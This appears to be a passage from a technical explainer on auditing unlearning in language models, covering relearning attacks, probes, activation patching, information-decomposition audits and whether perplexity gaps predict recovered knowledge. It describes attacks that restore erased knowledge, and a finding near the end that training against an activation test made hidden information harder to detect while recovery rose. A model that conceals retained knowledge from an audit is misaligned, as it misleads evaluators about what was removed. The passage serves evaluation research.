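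Some methods have resisted relearning fairly well. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, researchers retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics. After 1,000 steps, it answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. But relearning raised accuracy to 58% in another of the paper's tests, and the researchers conclude that the method is still vulnerable.

Models that behave alike after unlearning can differ in how much they regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares two unlearning methods whose models have nearly the same accuracy on forgotten questions. After relearning, one method's models recovered consistently less. Models with equal accuracy can still have different perplexity gaps, so the gap might have distinguished these models before relearning.

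A stricter comparison uses a model that never had a certain capability. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a capable model to behave like such a model. The once-capable model still relearned the capability faster than the other model learned it for the first time. If the two models also assigned matching probabilities to true and false answers, the perplexity gap could not have revealed this difference.

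### Probing for the answer inside the model

Researchers can also look for a fact in a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. An early target was "Who's Harry Potter", a 2023 version of Llama-2-7B that two researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. The model's score on their own measure of familiarity with the books had dropped by 77%.

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that the unlearned model still answered trivia questions about the books roughly as well as the original. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to pick the correct one of two answers from each model's activations. On easy questions, the probes were as accurate with the unlearned model as with the original.

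Some of the easy answers may have been guessable, and there was no comparison with a model that had never read about Harry Potter to rule this out. Probes can miss knowledge too. Deeb and Roger note that probes did poorly on RMU models from which other methods could still extract answers.

### Activation patching

Probing can show that an outside classifier can extract an answer from the activations, but not that a language model could use that information. Activation patching tests whether a model can use it by copying activations from one model into another. Lee and colleagues based their unlearning depth score on this method.

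The first step is to give the original model a question and its true answer, and record the log-probability of the words that name the fact. The next is to run the retain-only model on the same text and copy its activations at one layer into the original model, at the positions where the model predicts those words. The original model's later layers then finish the computation. If the log-probability falls, that layer of the original model was carrying information that the retain-only model lacks.

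They repeat the test with activations from the unlearned model. If unlearning removed the information, the log-probability should fall about as far as it did with the retain-only model. If it hardly falls, the original model can still read out the fact from the unlearned model's activations. For each layer, they calculate

erasure = fall with the unlearned model's activations ÷ fall with the retain-only model's activations,

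and limit the result to between 0 and 1. The depth score is a weighted average over the layers that carry the information, with more weight for layers where the retain-only activations cause a larger fall. A score of 0 means that the fact is intact, and 1 means that it has gone as completely as from a retain-only model.

In one of Lee and colleagues' case studies, where the answer was "historical fiction", the model had learned to prefer refusals to the trained answers. The logit lens, a simpler method than patching that decodes activations directly into words, put erasure at 0.80, while patching put it at 0.21. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can change how a model represents a fact, so that direct decoding fails even though the original model's later layers can still decode it.

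In this case, the answer's likelihood would also have revealed the surviving knowledge. Patching the last layer, which almost reproduces the unlearned model's own predictions, lowered the log-probability per token by 0.44, compared with 1.71 for the retain-only model. Given the opening of the answer, the unlearned model therefore gave each token of "historical fiction" about 65% of the original model's probability, compared with 18% for the retain-only model.

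Results based on activations and outputs differed more clearly when Lee and colleagues compared whole methods. The middle column of the table shows how closely a model resembled one trained only on the retained data under likelihood-based membership inference attacks. Higher values are better in both columns. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens to forget.

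| Method | Resemblance under membership attacks | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.875 | 0.619 |
| UNDIAL | 0.091 | 0.871 |
| Refusal training | 0.000 | 0.251 |

Judged by its outputs, a model unlearned with NPO looks close to the retain-only standard, but its activations retain much of the information. UNDIAL shows the opposite pattern. The attacks score the whole trained text, while patching scores only the words that state the fact, so a sentence could still score as trained text after the model has lost the name or genre in it.

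In another model trained to refuse, the depth score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names and book titles. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" acts as a denial of "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a name or title. Another possible reason is that a yes-or-no answer begins with the fact, so the refusal competes with it directly.

A low depth score doesn't prove that the unlearned model could produce the answer on its own. If its activations at a middle layer identify Carmen Montenegro but contain nothing about her genre, the original model's later layers might supply the genre, and the score would count it as surviving in the unlearned model. The method also needs the original model, which an outsider might not have. A retain-only model is less essential, because ranking 150 unlearned models without one gave almost the same order as ranking them with one.

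Different activations alone are not evidence that a model has retained the forgotten data. *Erased, but Not Gone* proves that an image classifier can match a retrained model's output on every example and still represent the examples differently internally. For instance, one layer could rearrange the activations and the next could undo the change, without storing any forgotten data. The proof does mean that matching outputs, including matching perplexity gaps, cannot show that two models are the same internally.

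### An audit that compares information

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, instead used probes to test whether the activations reveal that a text belonged to the forget set. They divide the information about membership into four parts: what is only in the original model, what is only in the unlearned model, what is in both, and what can be obtained only by combining the two.

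They call the shared part "residual knowledge". To estimate it, they train one classifier on each model's activations and require the two classifiers to agree. The result is a lower bound, because a better classifier might find more.

On TOFU with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the shared information was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. For a model trained without the forget set, it was 0.002 bits. This near-zero control value suggests that the classifiers were not simply detecting differences between the forgotten authors' names and the others.

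However, a model can detect that a question belongs to the forget set without retaining the answer. A model that refuses questions about certain authors has to distinguish those authors from others, so its activations would probably reveal which authors they are even if it had lost every fact about them. This "residual knowledge" is therefore weaker evidence than an excess perplexity gap that the model still stores an author's birthplace or genre.

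### Does the size of the gap predict recovery?

No published study appears to have correlated the size of the perplexity gap with the speed of relearning or the rate of leakage. The truth ratio's low robustness scores for relearning do not show whether they are related, because the scores measure how much the ratio changes, not whether its starting value predicts what knowledge returns.

The closest evidence comes from other scores based on likelihood. Goel and colleagues tested whether a membership inference score could predict the success of two attacks that reverse unlearning. Across three families of models, the score's correlation with success was 0.39 to 0.51 for an attack that used further training and 0.24 to 0.44 for one that altered activations. Their own audit had higher correlations, at 0.60 to 0.71 for the first attack and 0.45 to 0.56 for the second. Likelihoods therefore give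 some indication of how easily unlearning can be reversed, but a membership inference score doesn't compare true answers with false ones.

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with 398 unlearned models from the TOFU benchmark and questions that the models no longer answered with the forgotten information. For each question, they translated activations from the middle and later layers into words and checked whether a word linked to the forgotten author was among the ten strongest. On a scale where a retain-only model scores 0 and the original model scores 1, the median unlearned model scored 0.69.

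They then retrained a selection of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with higher scores recovered in fewer training steps (rank correlation −0.70). Scores correlated more weakly, at 0.35, with the share of facts that returned beyond what a retain-only model gained. This weaker correlation fell only to 0.33 after the researchers controlled for forget quality and usefulness, so the activations held information about recovery that TOFU's truth-ratio test did not capture.

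Predicting which facts would return was much harder. The best predictor Song and colleagues tested was the probability of the true answer before relearning, and its AUC was only 0.58, barely better than chance. They suggest that unlearning mostly blocks a route that many facts share, so retraining on a few of them reopens it for the others. If so, the perplexity gap on a single question may also be a poor predictor of whether that fact will come back. But it might do better than plain probability, because it corrects for answers that are likely for unrelated reasons.

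Song and colleagues trained models to lower the activation score directly. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after relearning rose from 28% to 39%. The training had made the information harder for the test to detect. Training a model to close its perplexity gap could have the same effect.
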